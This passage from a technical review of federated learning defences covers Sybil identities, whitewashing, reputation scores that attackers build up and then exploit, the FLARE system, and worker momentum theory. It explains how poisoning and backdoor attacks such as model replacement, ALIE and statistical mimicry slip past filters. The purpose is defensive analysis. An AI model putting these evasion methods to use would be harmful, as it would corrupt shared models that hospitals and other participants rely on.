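Published federated learning experiments that let a penalised client return under a new name are hard to find. Most experiments fix the set of attackers in advance, and convergence proofs usually make the same assumption. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (2026), for instance, has the same 20% of its 50 clients attack throughout each run and leaves trust-based admission for future work.

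*OpenCLAW-Nexus* comes closer to testing whitewashing. In its test, an attacker added 300 Sybil identities, each with a score of 0.5, to a network of 1,000 honest machines that anyone could join. The machines voted on whether to accept new versions of the model. When votes were weighted by reputation, 84.2% of decisions were correct, compared with 62.8% when each identity had to solve a five-second puzzle and 47.6% when votes depended on a fixed financial stake. One processor could solve the puzzles for all 300 identities in 25 minutes.

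The reputation scores can explain only part of this result. Established honest machines score above 0.85, so the Sybils would still have up to 15% of the vote, compared with 23% if all votes were equal. A waiting period may have contributed more, since new identities cannot take part in the most important votes for 100 cycles, but it does not appear to stop them from sending updates. The system also keeps an absent machine's score for only 100 cycles, so a client might be able to erase a bad record by staying away that long.

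### Limiting entry or making it costly

The main remedies exclude different people and reveal different things about those they admit.

| Remedy | Main cost | Privacy | Who may be shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of institutions | checking every applicant | the authority knows each member | individuals, unlicensed organisations |
| Device attestation | reliance on manufacturers | a fixed key can link a device's activities | people with old or modified devices |
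| Fee or deposit | money paid on entry | depends on the payment method | people who cannot afford it |
| Invitation | members' effort in vouching | reveals who knows whom | people without contacts |
| Anonymous credential | an issuer and an identity check | hides the name but can link updates | people without accepted identification |

Registration suits hospitals because public authorities already license them. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* tested it with ten simulated hospitals that trained a model to predict patient deaths. When half the participants were Sybils that trained on real records with reversed labels, every robust filter tested failed. With registration, the system admitted no Sybils, so the model performed as well as it did without an attack, even when 60% of the identities were Sybils.

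Registration alone did not stop genuine hospitals that reversed their own labels, but registration followed by the coordinate-wise median withstood both attacks. The system also rejected credentials that the authority had revoked. To prevent whitewashing, though, the authority must notice when an excluded hospital applies for a credential with a different account. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur recommends a trusted authority without explaining how the authority could ensure that everybody gets only one identity.

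Device attestation uses a key built into the hardware to show that a client is a genuine device. The manufacturer acts as the identity authority, as Douceur observes. Attestation would stop an attacker from simulating hundreds of phones on one computer, but an attacker who buys access to hijacked devices would still pass because those devices are genuine.

Entry fees work best when all participants are similarly wealthy. In Friedman and Resnick's example, cooperation over a lifetime is worth about 10 to each player, but money matters only a hundredth as much to a rich player as to a poor one. A fee must exceed 100 to stop rich players from cheating and then paying to rejoin, and at that price no poor player would join.

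A refundable deposit is cheaper for honest clients if the server judges them correctly. In Bouchiha and Blanc's backdoor tests, Multi-Krum rejected about a quarter of honest updates. If a single rejection forfeited the deposit, an honest client would lose it after about four rounds on average. Taking the deposit only after many rejections would protect most honest clients, but not those whose unusual data cause repeated wrongful rejections.

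Invitations have the weakness Douceur identified, because a few dishonest members can vouch for any number of fake identities. A project can hold members responsible for those they invite, but that discourages them from inviting unfamiliar organisations, including those with new kinds of data.

Anonymous credentials allow a score to follow a client without revealing its name. Friedman and Resnick propose the following procedure:

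1. The client creates a pseudonym with its own cryptographic key, disguises the key mathematically and sends it to an issuer with proof of its real identity.
2. The issuer checks that this person has no pseudonym for the project, then signs the disguised key without seeing the original.
3. The client removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the pseudonym.

The server attaches the reputation score to the pseudonym. The issuer knows that the client has a pseudonym but not which one. The client should wait before using it so that the issuer cannot identify it from the timing. The issuer must decide how many projects one pseudonym covers. If it covers more projects, a bad record follows the client to more of them, but observers can link more of the client's activities.

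A series of updates can reveal something about a client's data even if the client is unnamed. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues note that attacks that reconstruct private data need to link a client's successive updates. Their system prevents the server from linking them by sending updates through other clients, while randomly chosen clients keep the reputation scores. The protection fails if the server colludes with enough of the clients that forward updates.

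When clients cannot replace their identities, wrong verdicts against them are also harder to escape. If AFA blocks an honest hospital with unusual patients, the hospital could rejoin under a new account. Registration and one-time pseudonyms prevent this, so a project that uses them needs a way for clients to appeal.

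## Clients that build trust slowly before attacking

Registration and one-time pseudonyms tie a client to its record, but a client can also earn a good record on purpose and then exploit it. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025), a defence for mobile networks, lists this among the new weaknesses that reputation can bring into federated learning. There are three patterns:

- One harmful act after a long good record exploits the weight that the server gives to old evidence. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, use the name "traitors" for participants who do this.
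- Alternating good and bad rounds exploits the server's willingness to forgive. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025), a survey, calls this an on-off attack.
- Doing a little harm in every round exploits the filter's blind spot. The filter never rejects anything, so the attacker's record is perfect.

Attackers can also alternate in teams. Hoffman and colleagues describe an oscillation attack on file-sharing networks in which some teams rebuild their reputations while others misbehave. If 30 malicious clients form three teams of ten that take turns attacking, each client misbehaves in only a third of its rounds, but ten clients are attacking at any time.

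### How long the server should remember

AFA keeps every past verdict in a client's record. It blocks a newcomer after about six rejections in a row, but it blocks a client with 100 accepted updates only after about 125 rejections. With $s$ rejections, that client has the distribution Beta(103, 3 + $s$), which meets AFA's 95% test for blocking at about $s$ = 125.

Forgetting shortens the delay but makes honest clients' scores less stable. Scores in the table start from Beta(1, 1). The middle column shows how many consecutive rejections bring the score of a client with 100 acceptances below 0.5. The last column shows the standard deviation of an honest client's score after 100 rounds, if its updates pass 80% of the time.

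| Forgetting factor | Rejections until the score is below 0.5 | Fluctuation of an honest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 101 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 49 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.10 |

A factor of 0.99 halves the delay with almost no downside, so there is little reason to keep every verdict at full weight forever. Lower factors make the score fall faster after rejections, but also recover faster after acceptances. With a factor of 0.9, seven rejections take the score from 0.92 to 0.48, and a single accepted update brings it back to 0.53. Even a client whose updates have failed for a very long time needs only seven acceptances to bring its score above 0.5.

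Older reputation systems differed in how they weighted past behaviour. According to Hoffman and colleagues, CORE, a system for mobile networks, gave more weight to older observations so that occasional misbehaviour would have little effect. TrustGuard, for file sharing, gave more weight to recent bad behaviour, because a participant's past good conduct could otherwise mask it. P2PRep adjusted the weight of past observations according to how well they had been predicting behaviour.

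Changing the length of memory does not stop an attacker that patiently alternates between good and bad updates. If the score tracks the share of accepted updates and the server excludes clients below 0.6, a client can misbehave in up to 40% of rounds without being excluded. Chu and colleagues' periodic attackers, which attacked once every 30 rounds, would have stayed far above such a threshold. A short memory does, however, limit how closely an attacker can group its bad rounds. With a decay factor of 0.9, a client that repeats three good rounds and two bad ones falls below the threshold to 0.53 at the end of each cycle, so it would have to spread out its attacks or make fewer of them.

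The 40% limit also assumes that the filter catches every bad update and accepts every good one. Suppose instead that it catches 60% of bad updates and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones. A client that misbehaves in a share $m$ of rounds then has an average score of $0.8 - 0.4m$, which is still 0.6 when half its rounds are bad. At that rate, 40% of its 50 bad updates in every 100 rounds pass the filter, so 20 harmful updates enter the model.

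### What a good record buys

The 125 rejections in the AFA example are less serious than they may seem, because Muñoz-González and colleagues discard any update that fails the similarity test, whatever the client's score. The screening rule in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* also ignores trust and checks only the current update's usefulness, direction and size. With moderately uneven data, it rejected 96% of malicious updates. A version that only weighted clients by trust accepted all of them but reduced their influence.

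A good record therefore matters mainly when a harmful update passes the filter. In AFA, a client with 100 acceptances has a score of 0.97, so its update counts almost twice as much as that of a newcomer with the same amount of data. The client has no advantage over honest clients with equally good records. If the server also selects clients by reputation, a client with a good record is invited more often and so has more chances to attack.

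Some weighting formulas could let trust override the filter. *Secure-CHG* (2026) combines a client's contribution in the current round with its long-term reputation:

$$w_k = w_k^{\text{inst}} + \lambda\,(T_k - \bar T)$$

Here $w_k^{\text{inst}}$ is the weight the client earns in this round, $T_k$ is its reputation, $\bar T$ is the average reputation and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. The server replaces negative weights with zero and rescales the rest. The bonus is meant to protect a reliable client from small fluctuations. But if the filter sets a trusted client's current contribution to zero, the formula still gives it a positive weight of $\lambda(T_k - \bar T)$, so the server has to remove rejected updates before adding the bonus.

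Backdoors are the most serious case because one accepted update can be enough to plant one. If the server does not limit the size of updates, a client can send one large enough to replace the shared model with its own version, an attack called model replacement. A cap makes this much harder. With ten equally weighted clients, an update of the usual size contributes only about a tenth of that round's change to the shared model, so the attacker probably needs several rounds or a backdoor that the model learns easily. Lowering the attacker's score afterwards does not remove the backdoor. Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge that AFA may be vulnerable to such attacks.

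In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) tested backdoors in models that detect network intrusions. Two of ten clients trained the model to classify attack traffic as harmless when it carried a trigger. With a strong trigger, the attack success rate on one dataset was about 95% after only five rounds, whether or not the system used defences that compare clients with a trusted reference. These defences did not help on a second dataset either. On a third, they reduced the rate from almost 100% to between 40 and 59%.

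With a weaker trigger, adding a memory of earlier trust scores reduced the average attack success rate from 49% to 39%. The standard deviation across six runs was 25 points or more, and training lasted only three rounds, so the memory had very few earlier scores to use. The attackers also had no good record to exploit. Few experiments delay an attack, though Bouchiha and Blanc started one as late as round 60.

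### Slow gain and fast loss

Many systems make reputation easier to lose than to gain. Bouchiha and Blanc do this with their long-term score, which they update after each task. The old score keeps a large weight if the client's result is at least as high as the average reputation of all clients, and a smaller weight if it is lower, so low results change the score faster.

Suppose each new score is a weighted average of the client's old score and its latest result. For a client with long experience, the old score has a weight of 0.9 after a good result and 0.5 after a bad one. One bad task with a result of 0.2 then lowers the client's score from 0.9 to 0.55, and the client needs 19 tasks with a result of 0.9 to get back to 0.85. This would set back an attacker, but also a hospital whose scanner was faulty for one task.

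We can calculate how an asymmetric rule treats clients in the long run. Suppose an accepted update closes a share $u$ of the gap between the score and 1, a rejected update removes a share $d$ of the score, and the filter rejects a share $m$ of the client's updates. The average score settles at

$$R = \frac{(1-m)\,u}{(1-m)\,u + m\,d}$$

If $u = d$, this is the share of accepted updates. The table compares that case with $u = 0.1$ and $d = 0.5$, and with fixed steps of +0.05 and −0.15.

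| Share of updates rejected | Equal rates | Slow gain, fast loss | Average change per round with fixed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.79 | +0.04 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.64 | +0.03 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.44 | +0.01 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.23 | −0.03 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the asymmetric moving average reduces the share of rounds in which a client can misbehave from 40% to about 12%. It also pushes an honest client below the threshold if the filter wrongly rejects more than 12% of its updates, so it works well only with a filter that rarely makes this mistake. Multi-Krum rejected about a quarter of honest updates in Bouchiha and Blanc's backdoor tests, so a threshold of 0.6 would exclude a typical honest client there.

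Another weakness of the fixed steps is that a client's score tends to rise to the maximum if its rejection rate is below 25% and fall to zero if it is above. An attacker that stays below 25% ends up with almost the same score as a client that is never rejected, while an honest client just above 25% eventually drops to zero.

*KeTS* (2025) compares each client's update with its previous one. If their cosine similarity is negative, it discards the new update and immediately sets the client's trust to zero. This could catch a client that suddenly reverses direction. But late in training, honest updates are mostly noise, so two successive updates from the same client may be nearly unrelated, with a similarity close to zero that can easily be negative. An attacker that pushes steadily in one direction would pass the test because its successive updates are similar.

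*Fast, Private, and Protected* makes reputation scores recover slightly faster than they fall, to help honest clients that shared a round with an attacker. As a result, an attacker could ruin every second round it joins and still keep a score between 0.85 and 1.

In simulations by Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, reputation fell faster than it rose when clients permanently changed their behaviour. The reputation of a client that turned bad dropped quickly and had settled at the level of other bad clients by about round 260. A client that turned good recovered gradually and reached the level of other good clients only around round 360. Kang and colleagues' good-then-bad client also changed only once, so neither case covers a client that keeps switching.

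Making clients lose reputation quickly is particularly risky when they rate one another. Hoffman and colleagues point out that if a system gives more weight to recent bad behaviour but cannot stop false ratings, malicious participants can use those ratings to shut out honest ones.

### Limiting how much trust a client can save up

A cap on reputation limits what an attacker can gain by waiting. *Fast, Private, and Protected* caps reputation at 1, which is also the score given to newcomers. Without the cap, 50 good rounds would multiply a client's reputation about 9,000 times. With it, a client that has behaved well for 500 rounds has no advantage over a new one, and its first bad round lowers its score by 15%. The cap also prevents honest clients from building up extra reputation to offset later bad rounds, even after years of good service.

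The server can also limit how much of the score depends on past behavior. In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, the usefulness, direction and size of the current update make up 70% of the trust score. Past usefulness and recent participation make up most of the rest. A client that does as badly as possible in the current round therefore scores at most 0.3, however good its history. This leaves an attacker little to gain from building trust first, but it also makes the score close to a per-round filter, so tracking history adds little.

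A changing threshold starts lenient and becomes stricter as training proceeds. Honest updates vary a lot early in training, so a strict threshold would exclude many useful clients. Later, a client that still differs from the others is more suspicious. This also suits an attacker that waits, because the server is most lenient while the attacker is behaving well. The stricter threshold may penalise honest clients with rare data, whose updates can still differ late in training.

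### How FLARE scores clients

FLARE, by Younesi and colleagues, combines asymmetric updates with a changing threshold and gradual weighting. It gives each client three component scores:

1. The consistency score measures whether the client's update points in the same direction as the average of its own past updates. It is a moving average of cosine similarities, with a weight of 0.7 on the past.
2. The anomaly score measures how far the update lies from the average of all updates in the round, relative to the usual variation in each parameter. It is 1 for a distance up to 2.5 and then falls exponentially, to 0.37 at a distance of 4.5.
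3. The temporal score consists of the client's recent participation rate (70%) and the regularity of its response times (30%).

FLARE's published distance formula must differ from the one in its code, because it adds up the deviations of all parameters. In FLARE's network of 11.2 million parameters, an ordinary honest update would have a distance of about 3,300 and a score of almost zero. Dividing by the number of parameters before taking the square root would solve this.

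The server combines the components into a score $R$. It gives more weight to components that currently separate trusted from suspicious clients well, and adjusts the weights to the type of attack it believes it is facing. It then compares $R$ with a threshold:

$$\Theta = 0.5 + 0.4\,c - 0.5\,q$$

Here $c$ measures how far training has converged and $q$ is the share of clients that recently looked suspicious. The threshold divides clients into three tiers:

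| Tier | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | at least $\Theta$ | 1 |
| Suspicious | from $\Theta/2$ up to $\Theta$ | $R/\Theta$ |
| Untrusted | below $\Theta/2$ | 0 |

At the start of training, when no clients are under suspicion, the server excludes clients that score below 0.25. If 30% of clients look suspicious, the limit drops to 0.175. Younesi and colleagues lower the limit to avoid excluding too many clients during an attack, but a group of attackers could sacrifice a few members to make the server more lenient towards the rest.

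FLARE also adds 0.05 to a client's reputation for good behaviour and subtracts 0.15 for suspicious behaviour, so a client's reputation falls on average only if it misbehaves more than a quarter of the time. Younesi and colleagues make the broader claim that the losses from attacks exceed the gains from good rounds. Their alternating attacker misbehaves in 30% of rounds, so its reputation falls by an average of only 0.01 per round even if the server catches every attack. At that rate, its reputation would take 25 rounds of participation to fall from the starting score of 0.5 to 0.25, but clients in the experiments took part in only about 20 rounds on average.

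The published pseudocode weakens these steps further. It recalculates every participating client's score from the three components, which overwrites the earlier steps, so they influence only which clients the server selects. The pseudocode also applies the steps to clients that did not take part. A client below the exclusion limit loses 0.15 in every round it sits out, so it would soon reach zero and have almost no chance to return, although FLARE is supposed to let clients recover.

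None of the components is well suited to detecting attackers that build trust slowly. The temporal score doesn't depend on how a client's updates were judged, so an attacker that takes part regularly and answers on time scores as well as an honest client. The consistency score responds only partially to a sudden change. Suppose a client's updates normally have a similarity of 0.8 to its past average, and it then sends one with a similarity of −0.8. Its consistency score falls from 0.8 to 0.32. If the anomaly score stays at 1, the temporal score stays at 0.37 and the three count equally, the combined score falls from 0.72 to 0.56. With a threshold of 0.5, the client would still be in the trusted tier.

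### How well FLARE worked

Younesi and colleagues trained models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They used 100 clients with uneven data, ten of which took part in each of 200 rounds. They tested the alternating attack, several simpler attacks, and two that make harmful updates look normal.

ALIE estimates what honest updates look like and sends a harmful update that is within the normal range. The FLARE paper introduces another attack, statistical mimicry, in which each attacker mixes its honest update with an imitation of the average honest update and adds a small push in a fixed direction. Each push is too small to stand out, but the pushes add up. Mimicry exploits FLARE's weaknesses. Mixing in the average makes the update less unusual, and the constant push becomes part of the client's own history, so the consistency score does not register it as a change.

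The table gives accuracy in per cent with 20 malicious clients, for the full system and for versions without one of its parts.

| Attack and version | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating, full FLARE | 92.5 | 87.0 | 83.7 |
| – without the temporal score | 85.6 | 81.4 | 80.4 |
| – without reputation decay | 84.7 | 80.2 | 79.1 |
| – without privacy noise | 87.0 | 82.9 | 82.4 |
| Mimicry, full FLARE | 82.6 | 71.5 | 51.1 |
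| – without the temporal score | 77.8 | 60.1 | 45.7 |
| – without reputation decay | 70.1 | 69.6 | 42.5 |
| – without privacy noise | 73.8 | 60.4 | 46.7 |

FLARE performed fairly well against alternation. Younesi and colleagues report that it reached its target accuracy in fewer rounds than seven other methods, including Krum, FLTrust and RepuNet. It did much worse against attacks that hide their harm. Under ALIE, accuracy was 86.3% on MNIST but only 29.3% on CIFAR-10 and 22.6% on SVHN, where guessing among ten classes would give about 10%. The paper elsewhere reports the same numbers for ALIE and mimicry as F1 scores, so it is unclear whether they are accuracies or F1 scores.

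Under the alternating attack, removing the temporal score lowered performance by an average of 5.3 percentage points, and removing reputation decay lowered it by 6.4. Against clients that sent random noise in every round, the same changes lowered performance by 3.0 and 4.9 points. The larger drops under the alternating attack seem at first to suggest that remembering past rounds helps against clients that change their behaviour.

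FLARE's clients add random noise to their updates to protect their data, which should make learning and detection harder. Yet removing the noise lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points under the alternating attack and 8.1 points under mimicry. Under mimicry, removing the temporal score or reputation decay lowered accuracy less than removing the noise did. Younesi and colleagues take the small changes in other tests as a sign that privacy and robustness are compatible, but they do not explain why less noise would make the model worse. Without an explanation, differences of five or six points are weak evidence that any one component helps.

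The experiments also never removed all of FLARE's memory at once. The version without the temporal score still compared clients with their own past updates, and the version without the consistency score still tracked participation. The experiments did not test a client that behaves well for a long time and then attacks once, and the paper leaves backdoor attacks to future work.

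## What theory says about remembering past rounds

FLARE's experiments do not settle whether remembering past rounds makes a model safer, but a proof by Karimireddy and colleagues partly answers the question. It shows that a server that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds cannot always remove the error that attackers cause, however long it trains. The server therefore needs some kind of memory, but whether a reputation score is enough depends on the filter whose results the score is based on.

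### The limit for methods without memory

In these proofs, a client's update is a gradient, the slope of the loss on a small random sample of the client's data. The server moves the model in the opposite direction. Gradients from honest clients differ because the samples differ.

Karimireddy and colleagues call a method permutation-invariant if shuffling the clients' names every round leaves the model unchanged. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all have this property. So does a server that starts each round's calculation from the previous combined update, because it stores that update but not who contributed what.

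For any such method there is a training problem on which the expected error after $t$ rounds is at least

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_t)] - f(x^*) \;\ge\; C\,\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

Here $f(x_t)$ is the model's loss after $t$ rounds, and $f(x^*)$ is the lowest possible loss. The share of malicious clients is $\delta$, the variance of the honest gradients is $\sigma^2$, $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and $C$ is a constant. Since $t$ does not appear on the right, further training does not lower this limit. The limit is higher when $\mu$ is smaller, because the same push from malicious clients then moves the model further.

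The theorem assumes that all honest clients draw on the same kind of data, that the attackers see everything the honest clients compute, and that the same clients are malicious throughout. It also requires at least $4(1+\ln t)$ attackers for $t$ rounds, which is 32 for 1,000 rounds and 41 for 10,000. It shows that a bad case exists, but real training runs may do better.

The proof compares two situations that look the same to the server. Take 100 clients, a model with a single parameter $x$, and $\sigma = \mu = 1$.

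- In the first situation everyone is honest. A client's gradient is usually $x$, but one time in 30 it is $x - 5.5$. These rare values are genuine data, and they put the best parameter at 0.18.
- In the second, honest gradients are always $x$ and the best parameter is 0. Twenty attackers send $x - 5.5$ just as often as it would have appeared in the first situation, about 3.3 times per round in total.

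In the first situation, every client sends the rare value about once in 30 rounds. In the second, only the same 20 clients ever send it, each about once in six rounds. A server that ignores names receives the same numbers in both situations, so its answer must be at least 0.09 away from one of the two optima. A server that used the names could tell the two situations apart.

Practical attacks such as ALIE are less conspicuous. Each round's shift is within the normal range, but the attackers always push in the same direction, so the shifts add up. When Karimireddy and colleagues ran ALIE on CIFAR-10, every robust rule they tried, including their own, lost considerable accuracy.

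### Worker momentum

Their remedy is for each client to average its gradients over time and send the average, a technique called worker momentum. If $g_{i,t}$ is client $i$'s gradient in round $t$, the client sends

$$m_{i,t} = \beta\, m_{i,t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_{i,t}$$

and the server applies a robust rule to these averages. With $\beta = 0.9$ the average covers roughly the last ten gradients, and with $\beta = 0.99$ the last hundred.

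Averaging a client's updates over past rounds cancels out random noise but not a constant shift. If attackers shift a parameter by one standard deviation of the honest noise, the change is hard to notice in one round. But when the true gradient changes slowly, averaging with $\beta = 0.9$ shrinks the honest noise to 0.23 of its former size, so the same shift becomes 4.4 standard deviations, or 14 with $\beta = 0.99$. To remain hidden, attackers therefore have to stay much closer to the honest clients, which limits the damage they can do.

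With $\beta$ set closer to 1 for longer runs, the average squared gradient, which would be zero at a minimum, is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\delta\right)}$$

after $T$ rounds with $n$ clients. This does go to zero. Attackers still slow training down. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the bracket grows from 0.01 to 0.21, so reaching the same bound takes about 21 times as many rounds. Recruiting more clients shrinks $1/n$ but leaves $\delta$ as it was.

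Worker momentum is better protected than any reputation score against whitewashing, in which an attacker returns under a new name. Each client averages its own gradients over past rounds, so the server does not need to know who sent which average. An attacker therefore gains nothing from a new name unless it also increases the number of identities it controls.

Researchers are still extending the method. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) proves that averaging twice can cut the remaining variance by about half, and *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) combines worker momentum with a newer training algorithm.

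Averaging does not help with uneven data, however. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, calculated the error that remains after long training, with and without momentum:

$$\text{without: } \frac{\kappa\,(\sigma^2 + G^2)}{1-\kappa B^2} \qquad\qquad \text{with: } \frac{\kappa\, G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

Both expressions leave out constant factors. $\kappa$ is the filter's worst-case error ratio, which Bareilles and colleagues showed is at least one third when 20 of 100 clients are attackers. $G$ measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ because of their data, and $B$ measures how much those differences grow with the overall gradient. Momentum removes the noise $\sigma^2$ but leaves $G^2$. Ruan and colleagues also proved that neither method can guarantee a smaller error.

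Their experiments with 17 clients fit this well. When data were even and each client used one example at a time, adding momentum brought the robust rules from much worse than plain averaging to about as good. When data were very uneven and each client used 64 examples at a time, momentum made almost no difference. With four attackers, uneven data and high noise, momentum reduced the error but did not close the gap.

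A reputation score could not close that gap either. Ruan and colleagues cite an earlier limit that applies to any distributed algorithm, which is $G^2/3$ for 20 attackers among 100 clients when $B = 0$. An attacker can invent a dataset and train on it faithfully, and it will then have the same record as an honest hospital with unusual patients.

### When most clients are absent

Worker momentum was designed for clients that take part in every round. If only a few take part in a round, attackers may outnumber honest clients by chance, and no rule that uses only that round's updates is then reliable. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, point out that even a small risk of this per round becomes large over many rounds. If the risk per round is $P$ and rounds are independent, the chance of it happening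 at least once in $W$ rounds is $1-(1-P)^W$.

If there are 25 clients, five of them malicious, and each joins a round with probability 10%, attackers outnumber honest participants in about 7% of rounds. The chance of this happening at least once in ten rounds is therefore 54%. At 50% participation, it happens in about one round in 2,000.

Attackers can also choose when to join. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and join every round, while honest clients join one round in ten, attackers make up about 53% of the expected participants. Maric and Abbas suggest postponing a round until enough clients are present, and capping the weight of clients that join unusually often. They did not test either idea, and they stress that a round with too many attackers does not always ruin the model.

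*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) solves the problem by having the server store each client's latest average. In every round, the robust rule receives fresh averages from the clients that took part and slightly reduced stored averages for those that did not. The attackers' share of the rule's inputs therefore always matches their share of the whole population.

Otsuka and colleagues tested the method with the numbers above, 25 clients, five of them malicious. At 10% participation on CIFAR-10, robust rules with ordinary momentum collapsed in the first pass through the data, while the new method kept learning and usually reached the highest accuracy. It did poorly with some robust rules, however. The proof also covers far fewer attackers than the experiments included. In one of their simplified examples, fewer than about one client in 600 may be malicious when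 participation is rare.

The method suits a few dozen organisations better than millions of phones. For ten million phones and a model with a million parameters, the server would have to store about 40 terabytes of averages, most of them badly out of date. It would also have to recognise each phone and read its individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

### Remembering verdicts instead of updates

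Momentum accumulates evidence across rounds before the server evaluates it. In a reputation system, a filter evaluates each update separately and the server then adds up the results, so any evidence the filter does not detect in an individual update is lost.

The theorem on permutation-invariant methods does not apply to reputation systems, because they depend on client identities. This does not guarantee that they work, since the theorem also would not apply to a server that always counted client 7 twice. Karimireddy and colleagues mention reputation-like scoring rules among the few methods their limit does not cover, but prove nothing in the rules' favour. Chu and colleagues' error bound does not show that keeping past scores helps either, since it would hold equally for a server that kept none.

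Two methods with proofs, ByzantineSGD (2018) and SafeguardSGD (2020), come close to a reputation system. They keep running statistics of each client's gradients and exclude clients that stray too far from the median. Their proofs show that excluding clients based on their history can be mathematically sound, but that history consists of gradients rather than past judgments about the client. Karimireddy and colleagues consider permanent exclusion very risky. SafeguardSGD can instead clear its list of suspects at regular intervals, though the right interval is hard to choose.

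Verdicts can be enough if they come from good independent evidence. In *Resilient Distributed Optimization for Multi-Agent Cyberphysical Systems*, Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2022) studied networks of machines, such as robots, that can use the strength and direction of a radio signal to check whether a sender is where it claims to be. Each check gives a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 carries no information. If honest senders average above 0.5 and malicious ones below, and the checks are independent, the probability of misjudging a sender falls exponentially with the number of checks. With averages of 0.6 and 0.4, it is below 5% after 150 checks, by a standard inequality. Yemini and colleagues proved that, for strongly convex problems, the honest machines then find the best solution even if most of the network is malicious.

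A federated learning server rarely has such outside evidence. Its verdicts come from the updates themselves, and unusual data affect them.

### How many verdicts it takes

Suppose the filter rejects a share $p_h$ of an honest client's updates and a share $p_m$ of a malicious client's, independently in each round. After $N$ observed rounds, the share of a client's updates that the filter has rejected will be close to $p_h$ or $p_m$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. The server excludes clients above some cut-off $c$. To be wrong about 5% of honest clients and 5% of malicious ones, the cut-off must lie 1.645 standard deviations from each:

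$$c = p_h + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{N}} = p_m - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{N}}$$

Solving for $N$ gives

$$N = \left(1.645\;\frac{\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}+\sqrt{p_m(1-p_m)}}{p_m-p_h}\right)^2$$

For rejection rates of 20% and 30%, the formula gives $(1.645 \times 0.858/0.1)^2 \approx 200$ rounds, with a cut-off just below 25%. It is inaccurate for very small $N$, so the first two rows of the table use exact binomial probabilities.

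| Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | Rounds needed per client | Harmful updates accepted from each attacker by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 25% | 5 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 20% | 17 | 7 |
| 30% | 20% | 200 | 140 |
| 25% | 20% | 750 | 560 |
| 20% | 20% | never | no limit |

A record of past rounds becomes reliable fastest when the filter already catches most malicious updates, which is also when the record protects the model least. A filter that catches 97% of them almost stops the attackers by itself, so the record mainly helps the server recognise honest clients that the filter keeps rejecting. With the filter that catches 30%, a record could make a great difference, but by the time it is reliable, each attacker has put 140 harmful updates into the model.

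Greater certainty takes more rounds. With the 30% filter, reaching an error rate of 1% takes about 400 rounds, and reaching 0.1% takes about 700. The server needs still more if wrong verdicts tend to persist from one round to the next. If the correlation between verdicts were 0.5 for consecutive rounds and halved with each further round of separation, the server would need three times as many rounds.

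The forgetting factor also limits how accurate a score can become. A score with a factor of 0.95 fluctuates as much as a plain average of 39 verdicts. If one group of clients is rejected 20% of the time and another 30%, the score would misjudge about 23% of each group, however long training lasted. Matching a plain average over 200 rounds would require a factor of at least 0.99.

Averaging a client's past updates can reveal an attacker in fewer rounds than counting how often a filter rejects them. Suppose attackers shift one parameter up by a fifth of a standard deviation, and the filter rejects any update more than two standard deviations above the mean. The filter then rejects 2.3% of honest updates and 3.6% of malicious ones. A server that counted rejections would need about 1,750 rounds to tell the two groups apart, while one that averaged each client's updates for that parameter would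 need about 270.

These figures assume that honest clients resemble one another, since more verdicts do not correct errors that come from a client's unusual data.

Clients that attack only occasionally take much longer to identify. If a client attacks in a tenth of its rounds, the 97% filter rejects 32% of its updates, compared with 25% for honest clients. The server then needs about 420 rounds to identify the attacker instead of five. With the 30% filter, it needs more than 17,000.

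Akgün, Aydın and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks*, analysed attackers that may decide when to strike based on what they have done before. A fixed cut-off can fail against them. In their method, each machine compares its neighbours with the one it currently trusts most and changes the permitted gap over time. Mistakes eventually stop, but how soon depends on a minimum rate of attack. The proof also assumes that all honest machines earn the same trust on average, which uneven data would violate.

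### Hospitals and phones

If a hospital joins every round, the filter gives 200 verdicts on it in 200 rounds, which takes less than three days at twenty minutes a round. Even a weak filter can therefore support a useful record if training runs for a thousand rounds or the record carries over to the next project. In a run of 100 or 200 rounds, a weak filter's record becomes reliable only when training is nearly over or already finished.

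A phone sampled once in a thousand rounds would take 200,000 rounds to receive 200 verdicts, or about seven years at the training pace of Google's Japanese keyboard model. Even the five verdicts needed with the 97% filter would take two months, longer than that model's training run.

### When different clients turn malicious

These results hold only if the same clients stay malicious from round to round. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if a different set of clients can be malicious in every round, their limit applies to every method and convergence is impossible. In the example with the rare value $x - 5.5$, if the attackers were chosen afresh each round, the value could come from any client, just as it does when all clients are honest.

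Honest clients can turn malicious, which is different from whitewashing. This can happen when an attacker moves from one hijacked device to another, or when machines fail and recover.

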